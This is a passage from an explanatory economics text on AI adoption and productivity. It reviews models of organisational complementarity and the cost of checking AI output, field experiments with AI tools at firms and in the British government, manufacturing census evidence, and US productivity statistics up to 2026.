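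Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe built a model of this kind for the whole economy in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007). They used data on how American manufacturing plants change with age to set the speed of learning, and their model reproduced the main features of the slow transition after electricity and other inventions of the late nineteenth century. But it produced a similar delay for another technology only if firms had already built up a great deal of knowledge about the technology being replaced. So not every new technology brings a long delay, and for AI the delay would depend on how much of what an insurer's staff know stops being useful.

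If this explanation is right, the best-run old offices should be the slowest to switch, because they have the most to lose. Damron's study of cotton mills doesn't show that pattern, since a mill's earlier productivity made no difference to whether it adopted electricity. The explanation would also be weaker if incumbents' new sites, with new staff and their own customers, did no better than their old offices.

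### Adding AI to one of two linked decisions

AI that improves one decision in a process can also make the next step harder. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a firm that makes two decisions. In its retail example, one employee chooses which product to recommend to a customer and another chooses what to stock. Without AI, the first employee always recommends the best-seller, and the second always has it in stock. With AI, the recommendation varies from customer to customer, and the second employee no longer knows what to stock.

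How much this matters depends on how tightly the decisions depend on each other. In a loosely linked firm, each good decision earns something by itself, since a customer may buy a second-best product that is in stock. In a tightly linked firm, only the right product in stock earns anything. Suppose the best-seller suits 60 percent of customers. Let a correct recommendation be worth 4 and a matching stock decision 2 in the loosely linked firm, let the two together be worth 10 in the tightly linked firm, and let each message between the employees cost 1. The model then gives these average returns per customer:

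| | Loosely linked | Tightly linked |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| AI, with no message to the stockroom | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| AI, with a message whenever the choice isn't the best-seller | 5.6 | 9.6 |

In the tightly linked firm, AI alone adds nothing. Every recommendation is right, but the recommended product is in stock only for the 60 percent of customers who wanted the best-seller anyway. Once the two employees communicate, the tightly linked firm gains 3.6 and the loosely linked firm only 1.2. If stocking were worth more than recommending, AI without communication between the employees would lower returns even in the loosely linked firm.

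Bresnahan argued that AI would spread mainly among firms with loosely linked operations, such as Amazon. Agrawal and colleagues agree when firms don't change how they work, but they find the biggest gains in tightly linked firms that do make such changes. Many bureaucratic processes resemble tightly linked operations, since a correct decision on a claim is worth little to the customer until finance pays it.

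The model optimistically assumes that the AI always predicts correctly, that everyone understands the messages, and that changing the firm costs nothing beyond sending them. It also treats AI only as a prediction tool, though AI agents do more than predict. Its most useful prediction is that tightly linked firms gain less than loosely linked ones when both add AI to one step and leave communication unchanged. If they gained as much, the model's account of why AI disappoints would be wrong.

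### The cost of checking AI's work

Even when an AI system does a step well, somebody may have to check it. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, modelled a firm in which junior workers handle the tasks they understand and ask experts about the rest. AI takes over the easier tasks but sometimes produces convincing errors. The firm has a worker check every output and redo the bad ones. Provided that AI handles only tasks the workers already understand, using it pays if

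error rate < (1 − checking time) ÷ rework time

Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to write a letter without AI, 30 to check an AI draft and 48 to redo a bad one. If the employee checks every draft, AI saves time as long as fewer than 62.5 percent of the drafts are bad. If checking takes 54 minutes, the limit drops to 12.5 percent, and an AI system that gets one letter in ten wrong saves about a minute per letter.

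The limit is stricter when AI handles tasks beyond the workers' knowledge, because the firm then has to hire better-qualified people to check the AI's work. In this version of the model, the firm ends up with fewer but more knowledgeable junior workers. If AI instead helps workers with tasks they still do themselves, the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers.

The number of workers per expert falls and then rises as AI becomes more capable. With one set of values that Xu and colleagues use, and an error rate of 10 percent, their formula gives 3.4 workers per expert before AI. When AI does 40 percent of the tasks, the ratio falls slightly, to about 3.3, because the firm needs fewer juniors but still needs most of its experts. When AI does 80 percent, the ratio rises to 5.8, because the remaining juniors know enough to ask for help much less often. A firm that cut its senior staff early,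 expecting AI to replace them, could therefore run short of people to handle hard cases.

Offices where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work should be the least likely to use AI this way. If they adopted it as readily as offices where checking is quick, and still checked everything, then checking time would not decide adoption. The model also assumes that checkers catch every error, so it overstates the benefit of AI in any office where tired people skim.

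Better AI does little to change this calculation as long as the firm checks everything. In the letter example with slow checking, an AI system that never made a mistake would still save only 6 of the 60 minutes. Checking one letter in ten would cut the average checking time from 54 minutes to about 5. Xu and colleagues rule out such partial checking by assuming that a missed error can cost far more than the task is worth. That may be right for a large disputed claim, but it is less likely for a small routine one.

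## Experiments with AI inside working organisations

To apply Xu and colleagues' rule for when AI is worth using, a firm must know how much time the AI saves and how often it fails, and most firms learn this only by trying it. Since 2020, several organisations have run comparison trials of AI tools during ordinary work, some with staff and some with customers. The tools usually help, but less than in the laboratory. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) puts productivity gains at roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments.

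### Customer support with an early language model

Customer support is one of the easier places to measure the effects of AI, because each chat has a beginning, an end and a result. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, is the best-known early study. It covers 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The AI tool used the GPT language models of the time to read each chat and suggest replies that only the agent could see. The company introduced it mainly in autumn 2020 and winter 2021, about two years before ChatGPT.

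The company chose agents at random only in a small pilot. Otherwise, agents got the tool after a three-hour training session, and managers staggered each team's sessions so that somebody could keep answering customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in chats resolved per hour after an agent got the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. They found that the tool raised the number by 15 percent. This method is weaker than random choice because managers may have given early training to agents who were about to improve anyway.

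The gain was about 30 percent for less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. When the AI software broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it.

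Each customer-support agent works alone, and the quality of one agent's chats doesn't affect anyone else's, so a faster agent completes more work. The gain to the company is less certain because it depends on how it uses the hours saved, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or wages.

### Faster chats at Alibaba, but the same number of repeat contacts

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomised trial on its shopping site Taobao, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial involved 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience, 2,895 of whom received an AI assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models to suggest a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with access used it in about a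 fifth of their chats.

Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the chat by 1.1 percent. The overall saving was smaller because identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Agents often had to contact the seller or get approval for a solution, and the assistant didn't speed up those steps.

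Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days stayed at about 38 percent. Ni and colleagues note that Alibaba did not change its rules on what agents could offer, so a better-worded reply could please a customer without solving the problem. At the imaginary insurer, AI could similarly help a claims handler write a kinder letter about a payment that still needs a signature.

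Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into five groups by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest, where repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. The top agents seem to have spent longer in other chats before coming back to a waiting customer, although the evidence for this is borderline.

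These estimates by skill are less reliable than the averages. Customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, so some agents must have landed in the bottom group through bad luck, and their ratings would tend to recover with or without AI. Among agents with the assistant, the bottom group's average rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the effect that Ni and colleagues attribute to access. That implies almost no recovery among similar agents without the assistant, which is surprising. The estimate may include some ordinary recovery, and the top group's ratings could have fallen partly because they had been high by chance.

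### Seven uses of AI at one online retailer

Measuring sales gets closer to what a firm cares about. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised trials at a large cross-border shopping site between September 2023 and June 2024. One team built all seven applications. In each trial, the company kept its usual practice for the comparison group and changed only the use of AI for the treatment group.

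| Use of AI | Size and length of trial | Usual practice | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | 44,614 customers, two months | Automatic message that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | 1.8 million customers, nine days per language | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | 4.8 million customers, one week per language | Human descriptions, often minimal or missing | Sales up 2.1% |
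| Writing phone notifications | 13.7 million customers, one day | About 2,000 standard messages | No detectable effect on sales |
| Rewriting titles for Google adverts | 1.2 million products, twelve days | Sellers' own titles | No detectable effect on sales |
| Contesting customers' demands to reverse a payment | About 30,000 customers, two months | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
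| Translating live support chats | About 200,000 customers, one month | English-speaking agents without translation | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

The company's own analysts produced the last two results, without reporting whether they could be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues argue that the gains depended on what the company had been doing before. The chatbot answered questions that nobody had been answering, while the advertising titles replaced ones that people had already written. The best evidence comes from extra trials of the chatbot. It raised sales by 16.3 percent compared with no help at all, but the same chatbot did about as well as human agents in a direct comparison. Customers who got the chatbot with human agents as a backup spent 11.5 percent more than those who got human agents alone, although that result is less certain.

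The seven uses differed in more than the usual practice. Fang and colleagues suggest that the advertising titles did badly because nobody had adapted the AI model to advertising, so it left out words that shoppers search for. In the phone notification experiment, only about 40 percent of customers in the AI group received an AI-written message, which would have diluted any effect. Seven uses are too few to separate these explanations, and managers had picked the uses they thought most promising.

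Sales rose mainly because more customers bought something. Product returns didn't increase. Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the uses together would bring in roughly $5 of extra sales per customer per year. This estimate doesn't subtract the cost of building and running the AI, so it doesn't measure productivity. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company during the trials and a third was an employee.

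The chatbot result suggests that established firms could look for useful work that nobody does because it costs too much. That can be easier than improving a step that competent staff already handle, and it avoids much of the trouble of redesign because there is no old step to replace.

### Email, meetings and documents at 66 large firms

Most office workers don't finish a countable unit of work every few minutes, so Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, measured what 7,137 workers at 66 large firms did in Microsoft's software, without seeing the content of their work. A randomly chosen half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, video meetings and word processing. The trial ran for six months at each firm, between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four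 researchers.

Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of an average of 11.7. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week. They answered about as many emails as before in less time.

Workers used Copilot most in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings didn't change. They also didn't produce noticeably more documents. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner than the usual 12, but there was no reliable change in how long documents took overall.

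Dillon and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that one person can change how they read email, but shortening a meeting requires everyone to agree. For the typical participant, only 12 percent of close colleagues had Copilot. The researchers tested the explanation by comparing workers who had more and fewer colleagues with the tool, and found no reliable difference. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because even in the group with more such colleagues, an average of only 37 percent had the tool. Another possibility is that AI made meetings more useful, so people did not want fewer of them.

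The 3.6 hours saved on email may also be an overestimate. The software counted someone as still working on email if less than 15 minutes passed before they opened another message, so a person who checked email every ten minutes all morning would seem to have spent the whole morning on it. Copilot users dealt with their email in fewer, longer blocks, which would lower the measured time even if they spent just as long reading and writing. Fewer interruptions are still valuable, even if they don't free up that much time.

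Firms differed widely in how much their staff used Copilot. At one firm, workers who had it used it in 6 percent of weeks on average, and at another in 75 percent. Which firm people worked for explained about 26 percent of the variation in use, and their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained about 12 percent. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what the high-use firms did differently, though training and management are obvious possible explanations. All the firms in the study were large and had volunteered to try the product early, so the range among ordinary firms could be wider.

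### Product teams, programmers and central bankers

Another experiment tested whether AI can replace some coordination. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, to work on real product problems with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals.

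If this held in daily work, a firm could remove some hand-offs between departments, which is much closer to redesigning a process than writing emails faster is. But the professionals were producing proposals, and a good one still has to get through testing, budgeting and manufacturing. The trial didn't measure whether Procter & Gamble launched better products or launched them sooner.

Software developers are among the few office workers whose finished tasks are easy to count. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers, according to the literature review in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The review also lists a 2025 trial by Marsal and Perkowski, conducted with a central bank, among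 the studies in which weaker performers gained most.

That pattern is common but not universal. Cruces and colleagues also describe an experiment that offered AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. The advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. Unlike someone answering a support chat, who can copy a good reply, a business owner has to decide which advice to follow.

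### Two evaluations of Copilot in the British government

The British government gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which it extrapolates to 13 working days a year.

The figure comes from a survey of people who had Copilot, with no comparison group. Respondents chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The 7,115 respondents also seem to have been keener on the tool than those who didn't answer. Only 2 percent of them said they never used it, while usage records show that about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. On the extreme assumption that everyone who didn't answer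 saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, carried out its own evaluation. It gave 1,000 staff a Copilot licence for three months as part of the cross-government trial, according to Thomas and Woolgar (2025) in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*. About 70 percent of the licences went to volunteers, and the department assigned the rest at random to get a representative mix of staff, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The evaluators used diaries, interviews, usage records and exercises in which they watched people work. About 300 people agreed to have their data analysed, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

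The Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025) reports small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on writing. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. Users made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. People did some of the work only because they had the tool. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement among those who had it.

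The evaluation found no evidence of a gain, but there may have been one, since the study covered only a few months and about 300 people and did not directly measure a department's output. A colleague would have trouble noticing that somebody had saved 15 minutes. Still, the evaluation casts doubt on converting minutes saved into working days. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, gives an intermediate figure for another participating department, estimating that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

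People don't necessarily exaggerate how much time AI saves them. In the trial at 66 firms, Microsoft's records showed that email time fell by about 15 minutes a day averaged across everyone with access, and by 43 minutes for regular users. The 26 minutes that civil servants reported falls between the two. Self-reports may be roughly right about how long a task takes but still miss the time spent correcting slides or doing work that nobody needed. They also can't show what happened to the time saved.

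### Startups that learned how others had reorganised

None of these trials tested reorganisation itself. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, came closer in an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of the firms received AI tools and technical training. A random half or so also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their production around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

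The firms that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were 18 percent more likely to have paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They did not want more employees than the other firms, and they sought 39.5 percent less outside investment. One field-services startup replaced its chain of dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection with linked AI modules.

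This is the best experimental evidence that knowing where to use AI matters as well as having it. But the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average revenue gain may not reflect what a typical startup gained. For example, 90 of every 100 startups might earn $1,000 in both groups, while the other ten earn $10,000 each without the case studies and $27,000 each with them. Average revenue would then be 1.9 times as high with the case studies, even though nine in ten startups gained nothing. The programme lasted about ten weeks, so the experiment can't show whether the lead persisted.

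The extra revenue may not have come from better internal processes either. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, a trial registration that appears to describe the same experiment, includes encouraging firms to build AI into their products. Many of the new uses were in product development and strategy, so some startups may have had better products to sell.

The larger problem in applying this result to established firms is that startups have no old systems to replace. The experiment shows that information can be a bottleneck for firms that are free to act on it. A large insurer might read the same case studies and agree with them, but need three years to convert its policy records before it could act.

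### Why a successful trial may not predict a firm's gain

A trial can also mislead when workers depend on the same later step. Suppose that ten claims handlers each draft four decisions a day from a large backlog, and a supervisor can approve 40. The insurer gives an AI tool to five of them, who then draft eight a day each. The supervisor still approves only 40 of the 60 drafts, in the order they arrive, so the five handlers with AI get about 27 through and the others about 13.

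The trial shows that AI doubles the number of decisions per handler, but the office still settles 40 claims a day because the handlers with AI have only pushed their colleagues back in the queue. If the insurer gives the tool to all ten, each gets four decisions through, as before. Agents at Alibaba and the software company worked independently, so those trials largely avoid this problem. They are therefore weaker evidence about a claims office, where everyone's work passes through a few people.

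Trials can also understate what AI could do. A firm that tests a tool on a tenth of a team can't reorganise the team around it, and four weeks leaves little time to learn. If the J-curve is right, even a six-month trial of a real redesign might capture only the costs. Often nobody can measure the later effects, because the comparison group disappears. Alibaba, for example, gave the assistant to all of its agents the day after its trial ended.

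Most of the data come from 2020 to 2024, and the models have improved since then. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that over 70 percent of experimental studies tested simple, well-defined tasks. Today's models would probably save more time and make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, but they would not by themselves change Alibaba's refund rules or reduce the number of meetings colleagues hold.

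AI agents could change more, since an agent can take over several steps and the hand-offs between them. The closest test of this in an established firm was the trial of contested payments, in which the agent analysed the claim, gathered evidence and wrote the defence. Its success rate was 15 percent higher than under the old arrangement. But the trial took place in late 2023 and the result came from the company's own analysts, so it is weak evidence for or against the agents that firms are now installing.

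The ideal test of whether an established firm gains from redesign would randomly assign whole offices to four groups: the old process, AI alone, redesign alone, and both. The results would provide measured values for the payoff table in Milgrom and Roberts's argument. The startup experiment covers only part of that table because every firm in it had AI.

Such a trial would need many offices. Suppose that growth in output per hour varies between offices with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.2 points. By the usual standard, the researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, close to the whole gain that Damron estimated for electrified cotton mills. Four groups of this size would require 80 comparable offices, and few insurers have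 that many.

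## Measured productivity in firms that use AI

Without trials of that size, researchers have to compare firms that chose to use AI with firms that didn't. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares tens of thousands of American manufacturers, using surveys that the researchers helped the US Census Bureau design. It found that productivity fell at first after firms adopted AI, and that the AI users still in business a few years later had grown faster than other firms.

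### AI in factories before chatbots

The surveys cover AI use in 2017 and 2021, so they predate generative AI. A plant using AI in 2021 might have had cameras that learned to spot defects or software that learned to predict machine failures. About 23 percent of plants used AI in some form, but it covered only about 8 percent of production.

The 2021 survey asked plants whether they used AI in six kinds of work, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and which AI technologies they had. McElheran and colleagues gave each of about 28,500 plants a single score based on its answers. They measured the scores in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a plant's score and the average.

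In a simple comparison, a plant one standard deviation higher on the AI-use score had about 10 percent more value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases. But larger plants use more AI, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared plants of the same size and industry. When they also adjusted for machinery, management practices and workers' education, total factor productivity was 1.33 percent lower in the plant with the higher score.

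Plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 tended to use more AI in 2021, although the evidence is borderline. Part of the 1.33 percent gap may therefore have existed before the plants adopted AI. This would make AI look worse, the opposite of the bias that arises if well-run firms adopt it first.

### Where the 44 percent loss comes from

McElheran and colleagues also tried instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that led some plants to use more AI but had no other effect on their productivity. They used whether a plant cited a lack of AI expertise in the survey as a reason for avoiding or delaying AI, which about 12 percent did. The other plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was about 6 percent lower.

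If expertise in AI affects productivity only through the use of AI, then the extra AI must have caused the whole difference. Dividing the difference in productivity by the difference in AI use gives the effect of one full standard deviation:

effect of AI = difference in productivity ÷ difference in AI use = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 ≈ −0.77

The productivity figures are in logarithms, so −0.77 is a loss of about 54 percent in labour productivity. The same method gives −0.587 for total factor productivity, a loss of about 44 percent.

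This estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise. It is unaffected by plants that expected large gains and would have hired the experts they needed, or by plants that had no use for AI and would have ignored it even with experts on staff. Marginal adopters made up about 3 percent of the sample. They were more likely than the average plant to belong to a firm with several plants, but about 60 percent less likely to be highly digitalised, so their AI probably had poor data to learn from.

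Even for these plants, 44 percent is probably too high. The calculation multiplies the measured difference in productivity by twelve, including any part that AI did not cause. A manager who complains about a lack of AI expertise has at least considered AI, and may run a better plant than one who has never thought about it. If that made the complaining plants 1 percent more productive, it would account for about 12 log points of the estimated loss. The profit estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies a loss of about $11 million a year, the whole profit of an average plant in the sample.

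McElheran and colleagues tested their assumption on two groups in which expertise made no clear difference to AI use: firms with a single plant, and job shops, which make small custom orders. If the assumption holds, plants in these groups should be about equally productive with or without expertise. They were, but the margins of error are wide enough to hide a difference of 6 percent, so the test is weak.

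A third comparison followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and compared each firm with its earlier self, on the assumption that none used AI in 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2 percent lower productivity. Like Damron's comparison of cotton mills, this method removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, but it can't rule out that firms turned to AI because they were starting to struggle. All three methods point to an early loss, and a loss of 1 or 2 percent is much better supported than one of 44 percent.

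### Older firms lost more and recovered less

In the comparison from 2012 to 2017, the effect of AI depended on the age of the firm. Young firms gained immediately and old ones lost. The researchers' estimate for one standard deviation more AI is

change in productivity ≈ 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age in years)

By this formula, the effect changes from a gain to a loss at about 13 years. McElheran and colleagues estimated a similar formula for the growth of sales per worker from 2017 to 2021. Here are the results of both for firms of three ages:

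| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% higher | 0.8% |
| 25 years | 2.0% lower | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 4.0% lower | None |

The researchers' summary reports about 2 percent extra growth for young businesses, but under the formula, that figure applies to a firm one year old.

The average firm in the sample, which was about 25 years old, lost about 2 percent of its productivity and then gained about 0.3 percent over the next four years, recovering only about a sixth of the loss by 2021. The two figures use slightly different measures of productivity, but the recovery looks small. AI users had 0.8 percent more employment growth over the four years, in a sector where employment shrank by 1.5 percent. These figures are probably too favourable, because they leave out firms that closed before 2021. McElheran and colleagues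 also warn that firms with better prospects may have been more likely to adopt AI.

The plant records show the same pattern. Instrumental-variable estimates show large losses in plants at least 25 years old and no reliable effect in younger ones. McElheran and colleagues link about half of the loss in old plants to their abandoning structured management practices, meaning routines for setting targets, tracking production and fixing problems. In old plants with more AI, fewer shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures, and fewer knew the production targets.

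Old plants one standard deviation higher on AI use scored 0.83 standard deviations lower on management practices. An earlier experiment in Indian factories measured how much such practices raise productivity. Combining the two results gives a productivity loss of 32 percent, out of a total loss of 68 percent for old plants.

If this is right, AI damaged the routines that old plants used to learn from their own workers, much as Henderson and Clark would have expected. But the evidence depends on the same question about AI expertise. The researchers also compared plants in a single year, so they didn't see any plant give up a practice. Among all plants, those that did more monitoring and target-setting used slightly more AI.

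Other changes suggest that the plants had practical trouble as well as the uncounted investment that produces the dip in the J-curve model. Estimated by the same method, AI led to more half-finished goods on the factory floor, more robots and fewer workers. Plants that made a few products in large volumes had smaller losses, possibly because repetitive work gives AI more to learn from. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also had smaller losses.

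Studying plants one at a time may also miss some of the benefit to a large firm. A version of the same method found that plants that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it. That estimate is probably inflated for the same reason as the 44 percent loss, but gains at sister plants are plausible because one plant can pass on what it learns.

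### European firms gained in output per worker

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They matched survey answers to company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. AI raised labour productivity in the European firms by 4 percent on average. Employment didn't change, and workers at firms that used AI earned more.

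The researchers also used an instrumental variable, but a different one, assigning each European firm the rate of AI use among similar American firms. The American rate should reflect how useful AI is to firms of that kind, whereas a European firm's own choice might reflect how well it was doing. The method fails if the same kind of firm grew quickly in both places for some other reason. For example, if large software companies did well everywhere and also used a lot of AI, their success would look like an effect of AI.

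Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, or more capital per worker. As with the insurer that replaced $4,000 of labour with $4,000 of software, such a gain needn't raise total factor productivity, the measure that fell in the American factories.

This explains only part of the difference, because labour productivity didn't rise in the American plants either. It was 0.3 percent lower in plants with more AI, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The European study covers services as well as factories, and its definition of AI includes the analysis of very large data sets. McElheran and colleagues measured that kind of analysis separately to avoid confusing it with AI. Some of the European gain may therefore have come from older software.

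### Danish workers' jobs and pay

Neither study isolates generative AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard isolated it by linking surveys of Danish workers to official records of their jobs and pay. They found negligible effects, smaller than 1 percent, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

Records of jobs and pay may not show a gain in output, because they may look the same whether workers use the time they save to help more customers or to take longer breaks. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that chatbots had not yet changed employment much, but weak evidence about productivity.

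The same review reports less reassuring data on jobs in the United States, where companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of junior employees, aged 22 to 25, by 13 percent. It also finds that traditional companies often change little about how they organise work.

Company accounts still provide little evidence on the generative AI of 2026, and none of these studies tests AI agents. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms in *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived.

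### Size and age pull in different directions

Large firms are more likely to use AI. Hazan (2026) reports in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* that 52 percent of large firms in Europe use it, compared with 17 percent of small ones. Aldasoro and colleagues put the figures at 45 and 24 percent, and the productivity gains they found were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. A large firm can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more output, and it can afford the software, data and training that Aldasoro and colleagues found raise the return on AI.

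Older firms seem to do worse with AI. Among American plants of similar size, older ones used slightly less AI, and those that did use it lost more productivity. People who talk about "incumbents" tend to treat size and age as one trait, since large firms are often old. The imaginary insurer has the money and data of a large firm and the habits of an old one. Neither study separates these effects well enough to estimate the net result, and all the evidence on age comes from factories.

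An established firm may be readier to use AI if it has recently had to change for another reason. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used American job advertisements to test whether the move to remote work during the pandemic made firms readier for generative AI. A rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's share of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 percentage points. One explanation is that these firms had already moved their files online and hired people who could run digital systems. Job advertisements don't measure whether the firms then produced more.

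### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

If AI is making many firms more productive, the gains should eventually appear in national statistics. Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprinted the official release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 percent, and the agency's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that to 2.4 percent in December. Growth in the third quarter alone was 4.9 percent at an annual rate, the fastest since 2020.

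| Period | Growth in labour productivity per year, businesses outside farming |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but only to about its average since 1947. The pickup has been largely outside manufacturing, where productivity has grown by 0.3 percent a year since 2019 and fell by 0.1 percent in the latest year.

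### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI has contributed little to the productivity pickup so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

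Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a similar estimate in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He thinks AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. With average growth of 2.1 percent a year, productivity would have risen by about 14 percent by mid-2026, so AI's share would be around a thirtieth. Furman divides firms into some that have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI, a majority that haven't yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent that have learned to use it and gained a lot. This fits the uneven results from American factories, but the division is his judgement and not based on a count of firms.

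In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity. He calculates that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, although he too spoke before the third-quarter figures came out.

Others see a larger effect. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took a big upward revision to the statistics in March 2026 as a sign of gains from AI. Hazan cites Bontadini and colleagues, who attribute about half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI-related capital. But that category includes ordinary software, and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT. Hazan also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose researchers found that productivity had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than its pre-pandemic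 trend since ChatGPT's release. That would be a generous estimate of AI's contribution, since it includes everything else that improved.

The productivity revision that impressed Imas is weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raises measured productivity regardless of why hours were lower.

The national accounts don't record AI separately either, so economists have to infer its effect from differences between industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a Bureau of Economic Analysis study, found in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity grew faster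 in industries that used more AI, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. The paper doesn't claim that AI was the cause, and an industry such as software might have used more AI but would have grown faster even without it.

Any effect may also come partly from the companies that sell AI rather than the firms that use it. Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The developers' growth could raise the national figure even if their customers' productivity stayed the same.

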